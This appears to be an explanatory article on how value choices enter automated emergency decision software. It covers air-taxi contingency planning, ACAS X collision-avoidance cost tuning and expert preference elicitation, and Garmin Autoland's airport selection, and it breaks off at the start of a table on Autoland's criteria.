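# Who decides what "safest" means when an automated system must choose in seconds

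## How an automated system ranks responses, and where values enter

Aircraft, air taxis and self-driving cars increasingly carry software that can respond to an emergency without waiting for a person. The software scores several possible responses and carries out the best one. Before it can do this, someone has to write a value specification, which states in a form a machine can apply what the system should protect, for whom, and what it may trade away. Much of the specification concerns how to weigh risk to people in the vehicle against risk to people outside it. In aviation, the people outside are mainly those on the ground below the flight path.

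Eding Yi, an academic adviser at the University of Hong Kong, describes a typical case in the World Economic Forum's *When machines can make mid-flight decisions, who gives AI the authority* (2026). An air taxi, a small electric aircraft that takes off and lands vertically, is flying itself over a dense city. A thunderstorm blocks its planned route, its communications have deteriorated, and another aircraft has entered the same corridor. The software must calculate several responses within seconds. Yi asks who decides what "safest" means.

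### The decision in five steps

The software estimates the situation, lists the responses the aircraft can physically carry out, predicts what each would lead to, scores the predictions, and acts. Values enter at every step, not only at the scoring. For example, *Airspace-aware Contingency Landing Planning* (Tekaslan and Atkins, 2026) presents a working planner for a Cessna 182 light aircraft whose engine has failed near Washington, D.C.

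Estimating the situation means working out where the aircraft is, how well it can still fly, what the wind is doing and who is nearby. All of this is uncertain, and the designer has to decide how the software handles that uncertainty. With a failing data link, the other aircraft in Yi's corridor could be in any of several places. A planner that assumes the most likely place may fly through a gap that a planner guarding against the worst credible place would avoid. The more cautious planner may then send the taxi low over houses. Tekaslan and Atkins leave out much of this uncertainty by assuming a known, steady wind and taking traffic density from one day's recorded position broadcasts, not from the aircraft in the sky at the time.

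An automated system can only choose from its list of feasible responses, so deciding what to include already involves a judgement. The Washington planner chooses among runways at six airports and leaves out parks, roads and rivers. This protects anyone in a park, but it also rules out landing sites that might have been the best option for the people on board.

Predicting outcomes requires a decision about which harms count, and whose. The Washington planner adds up the time the aircraft spends over populated areas and the time it spends in or near busy traffic, without predicting deaths. It ignores the people below while the aircraft is above 5,000 feet, where Tekaslan and Atkins assume their exposure is minimal. Aviation regulators more often count deaths, and they classify the dead by their relation to the flight. In *Third Party Risk Indicators and Their Use in Safety Regulations*, Jiang,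 Blom and Sharpanskykh (2020) describe the convention, in which crew are first parties, passengers are second parties, and people exposed for reasons unrelated to the flight are third parties. The classification can depend on the operation. People aboard an airliner are first or second parties if it collides with another airliner, but third parties under the definitions for drone operations if a drone hits it.

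Three measures recur. Expected deaths are the number of deaths in each possible outcome, weighted by that outcome's probability and added together. Collective risk is the expected deaths in a whole group, however the risk is spread within it. Individual risk is the probability that a particular person dies, per event or per year. If 2,000 residents each face a 1-in-20,000 chance of death, their collective risk is 0.1 expected deaths. Ten people who each face a 1-in-100 chance have the same collective risk, but each person's individual risk is 200 times as high.

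Expected deaths also treat a 1% chance of killing ten people as equal to a 10% chance of killing one. Some regulators do not. Jiang and colleagues describe limits, mostly for hazardous installations, of the form

P(n or more deaths) < C / n^α

where C sets the overall strictness and α the extra aversion to large accidents. With α = 1, the British practice, the permitted probability of ten or more deaths is a tenth of the permitted probability of one or more. With α = 2, the Dutch practice, it is a hundredth. Accident statistics cannot settle which α is right.

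### Weights, limits and priorities

The software scores its predictions using an objective, the quantity by which it ranks possible responses. The objective is usually a weighted sum of harms, where the weights set how much each kind of harm counts relative to the others. When the Washington planner picks a runway, half the weight goes to how easily the aircraft can reach it. Avoiding an airport with commercial traffic gets 0.15, avoiding a military airfield another 0.15, a favourable headwind 0.1, and the length and width of the runway 0.05. This sum leaves out the people who live beside the runway, whom the planner counts only later, when it draws the path.

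Weights can enter a ranking almost unnoticed. To compare whole paths, Tekaslan and Atkins combine exposure to air traffic and exposure of the population in the proportion 0.9075 to 0.0925, so a second at the top of the traffic scale counts for about as much as ten seconds at the top of the population scale. They base the proportion on the average densities on their map, to bring two unlike quantities to a similar size, and not on an estimate of how many people a collision or a crash would kill. In one of their test emergencies, the first path had 27.6 seconds of population exposure and 5.6 of traffic exposure, and the second had 148 and 0.32. The first path scores about 7.6 and the second about 14.0 (lower is better), so the path that exposes people on the ground less ranks higher. If a second of traffic exposure had counted for more than about 23 seconds of population exposure, the second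 path would have ranked higher.

A hard limit, by contrast, is a bound that a response may not exceed, whatever its other benefits. The US rule for rocket launches, the eCFR's *§ 450.101 Safety criteria*, sets such a limit. An operator, the company or person that runs the vehicle, may begin a launch only if all risks to the public satisfy the criteria. The rule makes no exception for commercial or scientific benefit.

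Designers can also rank responses by strict priority instead of weights, so that a lower aim matters only among responses that tie on the higher one. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (Halder, Kiltz and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a car stuck behind a broken-down vehicle. A path that collides ranks last, whatever else it achieves. Among the collision-free paths, the one that makes the most progress never returns to its lane, and it ranks below a path that makes similar progress and does return. Halder and colleagues see practical problems with weights, because a weight that works in one scene may fail in another, people misread what it means, and harms in different units need rescaling first.

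Someone must decide in advance what the system does when time runs out. Tekaslan and Atkins allow their search three seconds, about the time a Cessna 182 needs to steady its pitch after an engine failure. When the calculation includes both kinds of risk, the search has only a 36% chance of finishing in time and beating a simpler geometric path. The planner keeps the geometric path as a fallback because they consider having a plan more important than having the best one. The flight computer can fly the lower-risk path on its own or show both paths to a pilot or ground station and let a person choose.

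### Absolute and relative safety

A designer cannot choose among these rules from the word "safe" alone, because it can mean either no risk at all (the absolute sense) or a risk low enough to accept (the relative sense). Nolte, Brettin and colleagues (2025), in *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk*, found both senses in a single German regulation on automated vehicles. One clause requires authorities to revoke a permit if hazards to life and limb "cannot be ruled out". Another requires only that the vehicle add no significant danger beyond the general risk typical of local road traffic. Read literally, the absolute wording would forbid every automated vehicle, because no complex system is free of risk. The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 avoids this contradiction by requiring an "acceptably safe standard", at least equal to that of careful and competent human drivers.

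Only the relative sense of "safe" is useful in an emergency. Every response open to the air taxi in the storm carries some risk, so none is safe in the absolute sense, and that sense can't be used to rank them. But the relative sense depends on which risks are "acceptable", and it doesn't specify who decides that. ISO 26262, an international standard for the safety of electronic systems in road vehicles, bases the judgment on "valid societal moral concepts" without listing any. UL 4600, a standard for autonomous vehicles, leaves it to whoever writes the safety case, the structured argument that a system is safe.

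Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, think the deeper problem is treating safety as a quantity to optimise. They imagine a technology that halves road deaths but doubles pedestrian deaths. If 20 of every 100 people killed on the road had been pedestrians, the new figures would be 40 out of 50, and many people would still refuse to call the result safe. Similarly, a vehicle programmed to roll through stop signs might reduce rear-end collisions, but it would still be breaking traffic law. Koopman and Widen therefore propose that a system is acceptably safe when it satisfies a set of constraints drawn from everyone it may affect. These constraints can cap total or individual risk, forbid shifting risk onto a vulnerable group, or require obedience to the law.

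Nolte and colleagues object that broader definitions of risk already leave room for such concerns, and that Koopman and Widen's wide notion of "loss" describes the effects of harm when it should describe the harm itself. Nolte and colleagues define harm as the violation of what stakeholders need and value. Their objection is fair about terminology, but it does not address the pedestrian case, where a single total hides who bears the risk. The constraint-based definition has a different weakness, because it sorts responses into permitted and forbidden, and an emergency may leave several permitted responses or none.

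### A worked example

In an invented case, an air taxi with four passengers can fly on to the vertiport (its intended landing pad), land in a park, or ditch in a river. The software has estimated the expected deaths for each response.

| Response | Passengers | People on the ground | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: fly on to the vertiport | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.120 |
| B: land in a park | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.090 |
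| C: ditch in a river | 0.12 | 0.001 | 0.121 |

A rule that gives passengers strict priority selects A, while one that minimizes the total selects B. A hard limit of 0.01 expected deaths on the ground excludes A and B and leaves C, which raises each passenger's risk of death from 0.5% under A to 3%. All three rules use the same predictions, and there are moral arguments for each.

A weight shows where the answers change over. Let the objective be passenger deaths plus w times ground deaths, with the lowest score winning. A beats B when

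0.02 + 0.10w < 0.06 + 0.03w

which holds for w below about 0.57. B beats C when

0.06 + 0.03w < 0.12 + 0.001w

which holds for w below about 2.07. So A wins if a death on the ground counts for less than about 0.57 of a passenger's death, C wins if it counts for more than about 2.07, and B wins in between. Equal weight, w = 1, falls well inside B's range. A designer who was unsure whether the right number was 0.8 or 1.5 would not need to settle it for this emergency, though another emergency would have other thresholds.

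How risk is spread among people can change the result again. Suppose option A exposes each of 2,000 residents on the ground to a 1-in-20,000 chance of death, B exposes each of three people in the park to a 1-in-100 chance, and C exposes one person in a boat to a 1-in-1,000 chance. A rule that no one on the ground may face more than a 1-in-500 chance of death now excludes B. Of the two remaining options, A has a slightly lower total risk, so the system chooses it. The limit protects three people from a serious danger but raises expected deaths on the ground from 0.03 to 0.10.

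A very small w puts passengers first in this case, but it may not in others. If another emergency offers a choice between 0.020 passenger deaths with 0.10 on the ground and 0.021 with none, a system that gives passengers strict priority chooses the first option. A system that uses the weighted sum does so only if w is below 0.01. The closer the passenger figures, the smaller w must be, so no positive w works in every case. Halder and colleagues show more generally that weights cannot reproduce a strict priority except under special conditions, for instance when each aim is either met or not met. Their planner sorts the violations of each aim into bands and treats results in the same band as ties. If the air taxi's software used bands 0.1 wide for passenger deaths, A and B would tie, and the software would choose B based on the ground figures. The width of the bands would then matter as much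 as any weight.

Strict limits can rule out every response. If the ground limit were 0.0005 instead of 0.01, no response would pass, but the aircraft would still have to come down somewhere. In this situation, Halder and colleagues have the planner look for the response that breaks its requirements least, in an order of priority that someone still has to set.

### When the choice is made

The software can compute any of these rankings almost at once, but its sensor data doesn't contain w, the limit or the order of priority. Yi's article for the World Economic Forum traces a system's decision logic to choices by developers, manufacturers, operators and regulators. Those choices come before the flight, and some come before certification, the regulator's formal approval that a design meets the required standard.

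NASA engineers built this separation into a design called the Expandable Variable Autonomy Architecture. Mark Skoog, who led the project, explained it in Aviation Week's *Giving Autonomous Aircraft a Moral Compass* (2021). Separate monitors watch for separate dangers, such as the ground or other aircraft. When two of them call for opposite manoeuvres, each reports how bad the consequences would be if it did not get control. A selector that Skoog calls the moral compass then gives control to the monitor that reports the worst consequences. Skoog stressed that the architecture does not dictate how to weigh one consequence against another. A regulator, or whoever else has authority over the place where the aircraft flies, supplies those rules beforehand. ACAS X, a family of aircraft collision-avoidance systems, goes further and chooses its manoeuvres from a table of penalties that engineers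 computed in advance. The air taxi in the storm would likewise spend its few seconds applying a ranking that people fixed months or years before take-off.

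## How aircraft collision avoidance assigns costs to manoeuvres, and who set the costs

Since the 1990s, large aircraft have carried the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), software that tells pilots to climb, descend or limit their vertical speed when a collision may be less than a minute away. Its successor, ACAS X, chooses among the same manoeuvres by comparing costs. Its developers have published much, but not all, of how they set those costs.

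### TCAS and its fixed rules

Two mid-air collisions over California, at San Diego in 1978 and Cerritos in 1986, killed 226 people and led Congress to require an onboard collision avoidance system (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, 2012). The system, TCAS, sends radio queries to the transponders of nearby aircraft and works out their distance, bearing and altitude from the replies. If an aircraft may become a threat, the pilots hear a traffic alert, which prompts them to look for that aircraft. If the danger grows, they hear a resolution advisory, which tells them what vertical speed to fly or to avoid. Pilots' procedures give the advisory priority over any conflicting instruction from air traffic control.

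In *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Katz, Moss and colleagues (2025) describe how TCAS picks an advisory. The software extends both flight paths in straight lines and computes how soon and how closely the aircraft will pass. If both figures fall below fixed thresholds, it projects a standard climb and a standard descent, allowing five seconds in each for the pilots to react. TCAS picks the direction that gives more vertical separation, then issues the weakest advisory in that direction that still gives the required separation. In one example, the required separation is 400 feet and the better direction is down. Slowing or stopping the climb would leave too little room, but descending at 1,500 feet per minute would leave enough, so TCAS issues that advisory instead of a descent at 2,500 feet per minute.

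An advisory must provide the required separation, and the system compares disruption to the flight only among advisories that do. The rules depend heavily on pilots behaving as the designers expected, and pilots did not do so in the 2002 collision over Überlingen, Germany.

TCAS also produces many unnecessary alerts. *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System* (Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson, 2013) reports that more than 80% of recorded TCAS alerts in the United States came during normal operations. About half came from aircraft passing each other with a planned vertical gap of 500 feet. Olszta and Olson, who analysed 36,689 advisories from five busy terminal areas in 2011, noted that some aviation organisations wanted fewer. But the rules were hard to change. By 2010 engineers no longer had the reasoning behind some of them, and one small set of revisions took nearly six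 years to develop and validate.

### How ACAS X computes its table

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began formal research on a replacement in 2009, and MIT Lincoln Laboratory developed its logic. The new system, ACAS X, replaces rules with a table that lists a cost for every available advisory in every situation, and the software issues the advisory with the lowest cost.

Five variables describe the situation: the difference in altitude between the two aircraft, the vertical speed of each, the advisory already in force, and the time until the aircraft lose horizontal separation. The last variable stands in for all horizontal movement, which a climb or descent can't change much. This keeps the table small enough to compute. Versions for uncrewed aircraft have a second table for left and right turns.

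A probabilistic model predicts how each situation may develop after each advisory. It treats the other aircraft's vertical acceleration as random, centred on zero, and the pilots' response delay as random rather than the fixed five seconds. The designers then assigned costs to events.

| Event | Cost |
|---|---|
| Near mid-air collision | Very large |
| Issuing an advisory | Small, and larger the further it departs from the current vertical speed |
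| Strengthening an advisory, for example from 1,500 to 2,500 feet per minute | Small |
| Reversing an advisory from climb to descend, or the other way | Larger than the cost of alerting, and infinite for any further reversal in the same encounter |
| Ending an advisory | A small reward |

The simplest case has a single decision. Let a near collision cost 1 and an alert cost c. If the system stays silent, the probability of a near collision is p₀, and if it alerts, the probability is p₁. Silence then costs p₀ and alerting costs c + p₁, so the system alerts only when

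p₀ − p₁ > c

If an alert would cut the probability of a near collision by 0.004, the system issues it when c is 0.001 but not when c is 0.01. With c at 0.001, the designers accept up to 1,000 alerts for each near collision prevented, and with c at 0.01 they accept up to 100. These values are illustrative, but every version of the table includes some such ratio.

Only the ratios between costs matter, because multiplying every cost by ten would change no decision. *Reward Function Optimization of a Deep Reinforcement Learning Collision Avoidance System* (Cone, Owen and colleagues, 2022) applies this to an experimental neural-network version for uncrewed aircraft. It fixes the cost of a near collision at 1 and tunes the costs of alerting, reversing and ending an alert between 0 and 1. Ending an alert has a cost because the software could otherwise avoid the reversal cost by cancelling "climb"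 and issuing "descend" a moment later.

A real encounter involves a series of decisions, which dynamic programming, the method behind the table, handles by working backwards from the moment of closest approach. An example with two decisions shows why the order matters. Let c be 0.001, and suppose that by the second decision the aircraft are equally likely to have drifted safely apart or to still be in conflict. If they are still in conflict, the probability of a near collision is 0.05 without an alert and 0.004 with one. Alerting therefore costs 0.004 + 0.001 = 0.005, compared with 0.05 for silence, so the cost of being in conflict at that point is 0.005. Being safely apart costs nothing.

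The calculation then moves back to the earlier moment, when waiting has an expected cost of half of 0.005, or 0.0025. Suppose an immediate alert would leave a 0.002 probability of a near collision, because it might send the aircraft the wrong way. Adding the cost of the alert brings the total to 0.003, which is more than the cost of waiting, so the system waits. If a late alert left a 0.006 probability of a near collision instead of 0.004, the cost of waiting would be 0.0035 and the system would alert at once.

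ACAS X repeats this calculation for as many as 10 million situations. Kochenderfer and colleagues report that doing so took about ten minutes on a desktop computer and produced a table of about 300 megabytes. The optimised logic sometimes waits when the other aircraft is at nearly the same altitude, which surprised many people who had worked on TCAS for years.

### From the table to an advisory

The system never knows the exact situation in flight because its sensors are noisy. Once a second, it estimates the probability of each possible situation and uses these probabilities to average the costs in the table. Suppose there is a 70% chance that the aircraft is slightly above the intruder and a 30% chance that it is slightly below. If climbing costs 0.01 in the first situation and 0.09 in the second, its average cost is 0.034. If descending costs 0.08 in the first and 0.01 in the second, its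 average cost is 0.059, so climbing is better even though it may turn out to be the wrong direction. The method is an approximation and can miss the best advisory.

The software then adds some costs that the table leaves out. Near the ground, for example, it penalises advisories to descend. If both aircraft carry a collision-avoidance system, the one with the lower transponder address chooses first, regardless of how many people are on board either aircraft. It sends the other a "do not climb" or "do not descend" message, and ACAS X puts a large cost on any advisory that would conflict with that message.

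### Value choices that look technical

Under the comparison p₀ − p₁ > c, the system alerts only if an advisory would reduce the risk by more than c, however large the risk is. With c at 0.001, the system alerts if an advisory would cut the risk from 0.005 to 0.001, but not from 0.9 to 0.8995. Katz and colleagues point to a region of an example table where a collision is imminent, neither climbing nor descending can prevent it, and the best action is to issue no advisory. This follows from penalising only alerts and near collisions. Another designer might warn the crew anyway, in case they can see something the model leaves out.

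The size of this silent region depends on how quickly the designers assume pilots will respond. In a simplified example, Kochenderfer and colleagues assume that every pilot takes five seconds, so the software issues no alerts for the last five seconds. If some pilots may respond faster, a late alert might help, and the silent region shrinks. The model behind ACAS X allows for a wide range of response times.

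Another choice arises when several aircraft approach at once. ACAS X computes the cost of each manoeuvre against each intruder separately and picks the manoeuvre whose worst cost is lowest. Suppose climbing leaves a 0.10 chance of a near collision with each of two intruders, while descending leaves a 0.12 chance with the first and 0.01 with the second. The worst-case rule favours climbing, but a rule that added up the expected near collisions would favour descending, with 0.13 against 0.20. Descending is better for the people aboard the manoeuvring aircraft, who face both intruders, while climbing is slightly better for the people in the first intruder. The worst-case rule limits the highest risk from any one pairing, but it may allow more near collisions overall.

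The five variables also leave out how many people each aircraft carries. The table therefore assigns the same cost to a near collision with a two-seater as to one with a full airliner. It contains nothing about the people below either. These omissions may matter little in most encounters, since everyone in both aircraft and on the ground wants to avoid a collision. ACAS X mainly trades off preventing collisions against disturbing flights.

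### What the tests measure

Collisions are too rare to serve as a measure of safety. Katz and colleagues put the current rate for jet airliners at about one in every 650 million flight hours. Developers count near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally. Fewer than one in ten of these would be an actual collision. The main safety measure is the risk ratio, which is the probability of a near mid-air collision with the system divided by the probability without it. A ratio of 0.1 means the system prevents nine in ten near mid-air collisions.

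The risk ratio depends on the simulated encounters and on what equipment the aircraft carry. Katz and colleagues cite an estimate that TCAS cuts the risk by a factor of about 8 when one aircraft has it (a risk ratio of about 0.125), and by a factor of about 62 when both have it and their crews respond (about 0.016).

Holland and colleagues compared ACAS X with TCAS on two main sets of encounters. To compare safety, they simulated millions of encounters using a statistical model built from nine months of US radar data. To compare alerts, they replayed more than 100,000 recorded encounters from 21 busy terminal areas. Where their text and summary table disagree, both figures appear below.

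| Measure | ACAS X compared with TCAS |
|---|---|
| Risk ratio | 1.48%, down from 3.60% |
| Near collisions caused by the system, as a share of those expected without it | 0.81%, down from 1.62% |
| All alerts | 50% or 59% fewer |
| Disruptive climb and descend advisories | 28% fewer |
| Reversals | 65% or 68% fewer |
| Advisories to cross the other aircraft's altitude | 53% fewer |
| Strengthened advisories | 6% more |

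The safety gain and the fall in alerts are both large, but the recorded encounters make ACAS X look better than it is, to an unknown degree. They were collected because TCAS had issued an alert, so they exclude situations in which only ACAS X would issue one. The team partly covered this gap by simulating particular procedures separately. In simulated approaches to parallel runways, the version that Kochenderfer and colleagues had tested a year earlier issued 2,783 more advisories than TCAS. The model used to produce the table had not included these approaches, and the developers later built a separate table for them.

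Holland and colleagues distinguish near collisions that the system causes from those that it fails to prevent, and they note that those it causes usually receive more attention. Many people would agree that causing a death is worse than failing to prevent one. The distinction guided what engineers examined, although the overall risk ratio counts both kinds equally.

### Fifteen months of tuning

Developers don't make the system as cautious as possible because it also has to suit normal operations, according to Castle, a speaker quoted by Flight Safety Foundation. He said a "perfectly safe" version could alert pilots all the time. Frequent alerts can also reduce safety. Smith (2013), in *Collision Avoidance System Optimization for Closely Spaced Parallel Operations through Surrogate Modeling*, reports that TCAS alerts so frequently on some parallel approaches that pilots often switch off its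 advisories.

The developers found the balance by trial and revision, producing nine versions of the logic over fifteen months. For each version, they ran the simulations, listed the behaviour they considered acceptable or deficient, ranked the improvements they wanted, and changed the costs by hand or by automated search. The first version reversed its advice nearly five times as often as TCAS. In one simulated encounter, it did so ten times in 21 seconds and still failed to resolve the conflict. The team raised the cost of a reversal and prohibited any later reversal by making its cost infinite.

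Early versions also issued fewer alerts than TCAS overall, but more of the disruptive instructions to climb or descend. The team responded by raising the general cost of alerting and adding the cost that grows with the change in vertical speed. Later versions more often told pilots to level off, which many already meant to do.

Engineers set the costs in ACAS X by adjusting them until the simulated behaviour looked right, not by measuring how much harm an alert or a reversal does. The value judgement lay in deciding what looked right. Their one general standard was that ACAS X had to do at least as well as TCAS on every measure, but they did not apply it rigidly, since the last version strengthened its advisories slightly more often than TCAS did. Holland and colleagues defend this as a trade-off for starting with the gentlest advisory.

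The standard also left a large choice open. It ruled out doing worse than TCAS, but it didn't determine how a system that could improve on both safety and alerts should divide the gain between them.

### Committees and certification

Formal work on an international standard was due to begin in October 2013, after these nine versions. RTCA in the United States and the European Organisation for Civil Aviation Equipment (EUROCAE) carry it out jointly. Their committees work by consensus and include regulators, aircraft and avionics makers, pilot and air traffic controller unions, system designers and aircraft operators. The design team regularly reports to the committees on safety and alert rates, and the committees discuss and approve the design.

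Other groups also test ACAS X. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) describes how a validation team searched for the most likely ways prototypes could end in a near collision, including cases where ACAS X failed and TCAS did not. The team reported its findings to the developers. The *European ACAS Xa CP1 validation report* compared TCAS with a revised version of ACAS X for large aircraft, using simulated encounters equivalent to about thirty billion flight hours. The report was meant for the EU's regulator, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency.

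The committees publish the result as minimum performance standards, which for ACAS X include the computer code. The FAA and its European counterpart then issue orders on how manufacturers should build compliant units. A manufacturer that demonstrates compliance is approved to install the system on a particular type of aircraft. The costs are therefore fixed well before an airline buys the equipment. Kochenderfer and colleagues describe a table that regulators can certify and hand to manufacturers, and that engineers can later replace without changing the surrounding code.

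### Asking experts to compare designs

The tuning team had to turn many opinions about good behaviour into numbers. *Multi-Objective Optimization of Next-Generation Aircraft Collision Avoidance Software* (Lepird, 2015), an MIT master's thesis sponsored by the FAA's TCAS office, presents a systematic way to do so. It uses preference elicitation, which infers someone's weights from their choices between concrete alternatives.

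Lepird used a search program to tune the costs inside ACAS X, which determine how it behaves. The program tried different costs, and simulations measured the resulting behaviour on several metrics, such as the rates of near collisions and alerts. A separate objective, a weighted sum of these metrics, scored each set of costs, and the program kept those that scored well. Each trial took 20 to 25 minutes on a large computer cluster, so the program also built an approximate model of the results to decide what to try next.

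Someone still has to supply the weights, and few people can say directly how many nuisance alerts are as bad as one near collision. Lepird gives an expert the easier task of comparing two designs and saying which is better, or that neither is.

The inference assumes that the expert has a set of average weights, μ, but that the weights vary a little from one answer to the next. If x and y are the two designs' scores on the metrics, the probability that the expert prefers x is

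P(x preferred to y) = Φ( μ·(x − y) / s )

Here μ·(x − y) is the weighted advantage of x over y, s is the spread that the varying weights produce in that advantage, and Φ turns the result into a probability using the normal distribution. (The thesis prints s², but its derivation gives s.) An expert nearly always picks a much better design but may pick either design when the scores are close. A "no preference" answer counts as evidence that the scores are close.

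Suppose design X scores 0.2 better than design Y on safety and 0.1 worse on alerts, and each weight varies with a standard deviation of 0.1. An expert who weighs safety and alerts equally, at 0.5 each, would prefer X with a probability of about 99%. For an expert with weights of 0.2 for safety and 0.8 for alerts, the probability is about 4%. If the expert chooses X, the equal weights become about 27 times as likely, relative to the 0.2 and 0.8 weights, as they were before. Lepird starts from a prior centred on the designers' own guess at each weight, updates it in this way with all the answers, and takes the average of the resulting distribution.

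In trials with simulated experts, the method recovered the true weights fastest when it picked each question to reduce the remaining uncertainty as much as possible. It also handled contradictory answers, which stalled an older method.

Lepird first tried the method on ACAS X with two metrics. The initial weights, which he calls naive, were 0.990 for the near-collision rate and 0.010 for the alert rate. After an expert compared designs, the inferred weights were 0.508 and 0.492. Each weight applies to a score that compares the metric with a target rate, so the nearly equal weights mean that reaching each target mattered about equally, not that the expert considered an alert as bad as a near collision. Whoever sets the targets has therefore already made part of the choice. The inferred weights produced designs closer to what the expert wanted than the initial weights, which had led the search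 to concentrate on safety and neglect alerts.

The full application had twelve metrics and eight adjustable costs. The team set the initial weights by intuition and ran the search for several weeks. The team then showed five of the best designs to what Lepird calls the international aviation safety community: the FAA, Europe's air traffic management research programme (SESAR), potential commercial vendors and pilot associations. These groups were to compare the designs "based on their stake in the project". They also commented that metrics 1 and 2 were better than expected, that 3 and 4 should improve even if 1 and 2 got worse, and that 12 needed work.

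| Metric | Weight before | Weight after | Mean result before | Mean result after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0750 | 0.0540 | 2.567 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.566 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 2 | 0.2250 | 0.0932 | 2.227 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.228 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 3 | 0.1225 | 0.1472 | 0.4977 | 0.4657 |
| 4 | 0.0350 | 0.0589 | 0.4643 | 0.4274 |
| 5 | 0.1050 | 0.0771 | 0.1097 | 0.1265 |
| 6 | 0.0175 | 0.1190 | 0.0033 | 0.0034 |
| 7 | 0.0350 | 0.0385 | 0.0097 | 0.0129 |
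| 8 | 0.0350 | 0.0448 | 0.0426 | 0.0295 |
| 9 | 0.1700 | 0.0371 | 0.1356 | 0.1479 |
| 10 | 0.0300 | 0.0470 | 0.6461 | 0.6298 |
| 11 | 0.1000 | 0.0500 | 0.1264 | 0.0123 |
| 12 | 0.0500 | 0.2320 | 0.0147 | 0.0143 |

The new weights match the comments. Metrics 3, 4 and 12, for which lower is better, improved, while metrics 1 and 2 barely changed. The programme's sponsors were pleased with the resulting designs. But the weights affect the outcome only loosely. The weight on metric 6 rose almost sevenfold and its result hardly changed, while the weight on metric 11 halved and its result fell by about 90%.

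Lepird acknowledges that the second search started where the first had stopped, so some improvement was likely with any weights, and that the team lacked the resources for a comparison run with the old weights. The test was also limited because five designs can differ from one another in at most four independent ways, so comparing them can determine at most four combinations of the twelve weights. The rest of the result depends on the designers' initial guesses. The team repeated the process several times, which may have helped.

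Lepird left the metrics' names out of the table to show that the method works "without putting our sponsor's priorities on public trial". Metrics 1 and 2 are probably safety measures, because their values are in the hundred-thousandths and millionths, close to the near-collision rates in the smaller test. If so, the experts' answers cut the combined weight on these two measures from 0.30 to about 0.15. That may well have been reasonable, since both results were already better than expected and stayed almost the same, but a passenger reading the thesis can't check it.

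### The public's part, and the case for experts

None of these accounts lists passengers, or people living under flight paths, among those who set the costs. They took part only indirectly, because Congress required collision avoidance after the accidents in California and the FAA is a public agency. Katz and colleagues say that the flying public must accept a new system, but they describe acceptance as a less formal process than certification, consisting mainly of explaining how the system works and monitoring it for problems. Regulators publish guides for pilots, controllers and the wider community, and agencies collect the data that aircraft broadcast with every advisory. These activities can reveal a fault or build trust, but they happen after the committees have set the costs.

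There is a good case for leaving those costs to experts. Hardly anyone could say what an alert cost of 0.01 would do without running simulations, and even the developers' first version behaved badly. Much of the dispute is about facts. For example, pilots and the people who study them are best placed to judge how often pilots can hear a false alarm before they stop trusting the system. The experts also largely share passengers' interests, since pilots are on board and airlines and manufacturers lose heavily from a collision. Passengers have little to object to when a new design has fewer near collisions and fewer alerts than the old one.

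This case is strongest where a design improves every respect of performance, and weaker where improving one makes another worse. In the comments on metrics 1 to 4, such a trade-off was judged acceptable, but engineering knowledge alone doesn't determine how much of one benefit to give up for another. Disrupted flights affect airlines and controllers directly, while passengers bear more of the risk of a collision, so they might prefer different trade-offs.

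Lepird's method also weakens the claim that only specialists could answer such questions, because people choose between two outcomes and a computer does the mathematics. They could make that choice without knowing how dynamic programming works, provided that the descriptions of the outcomes named the metrics. An engineer would still have to explain what a reversal or a near collision means, and small differences between rare risks are hard for anyone to judge.

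## How emergency landing systems choose where to land

Collision-avoidance software alters a flight for less than a minute, but an emergency landing system decides where the flight ends, so its choice also affects people at the airport and along the approach. Garmin Autoland, the main example in service, lands a light aircraft or small business jet whose pilot can no longer fly it. It was first certified in May 2020, on a single-engine Piper (AVweb, *Garmin Autoland Tops 2,500 Aircraft*). Garmin (2026) reported that more than 2,500 aircraft carried it by October 2026. *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland* (Daleo, 2026) reported only one recorded real-world activation.

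### From activation to landing

A pilot or passenger can start Autoland by pressing a button. The FAA's *Emergency Autoland Overview* explains that the system can also start by itself. If it senses erratic flying, it levels the aircraft and checks whether the pilot responds. If the cabin loses pressure, a separate emergency descent mode first takes the aircraft down to thicker air. *Garmin Emergency Autoland* (2024), a safety notice from the UK Civil Aviation Authority, adds a third automatic trigger, a long period in which the pilot touches nothing.

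A short delay gives the crew time to cancel. The Civil Aviation Authority puts it at up to 10 seconds after someone presses the button and two minutes after an automatic start, depending on the aircraft. Twin & Turbine (2023) reported 15 seconds' notice after a button press in a King Air B200, a twin-engine turboprop. The pilot can also cancel at any later point with the autopilot disconnect button. A longer delay gives the crew more time to stop a false alarm but leaves the aircraft without a pilot for longer in a real emergency.

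False alarms happen. *Air Traffic Management Considerations for Aircraft Autonomous Emergency Systems* (2026), a working paper from the International Federation of Air Traffic Controllers' Associations (IFATCA), describes a Cirrus jet that struck an unidentified object near Austin, Texas, in September 2024. Preliminary data show that Autoland activated twice, for 10 seconds each time, before the pilot landed the jet. Daleo's count evidently excludes these brief activations.

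Once it has control, Autoland sets the transponder to 7700, the general emergency code, and broadcasts a Mayday on the pilot's last frequency. It picks an airport and notifies Garmin by satellite. Unless terrain is close, it flies straight and level for 25 seconds so that controllers can move other traffic. It then makes a second call, giving the aircraft's position, the airport, the runway and the minutes to landing, and turns towards the airport.

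The system flies the aircraft down to the final approach fix, where the last descent to the runway begins, and circles there if the aircraft is too high. Garmin engineers told the magazine Twin & Turbine in 2019 that the system can change airports if the weather worsens before this point, but not after it. The system uses satellite positioning and a radar altimeter to guide the touchdown, then brakes to a stop on the runway and, on some models, shuts down the engines. It will not break off the landing even if something is blocking the runway.

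### What makes an airport suitable

Autoland searches for airports within 200 nautical miles, or within the aircraft's remaining endurance if that is less. The engineers told Twin & Turbine that the software gives each criterion a weight, ranks the airports and selects the best one in 0.8 seconds or less. The aircraft's manufacturer sets the weights, because aircraft differ in the weather and runways they can handle. The regulators' notices and the engineers' interviews list the criteria but not the weights, though they give enough detail to separate some limits from preferences.

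| Factor | How Autoland treats it |
|---|---|
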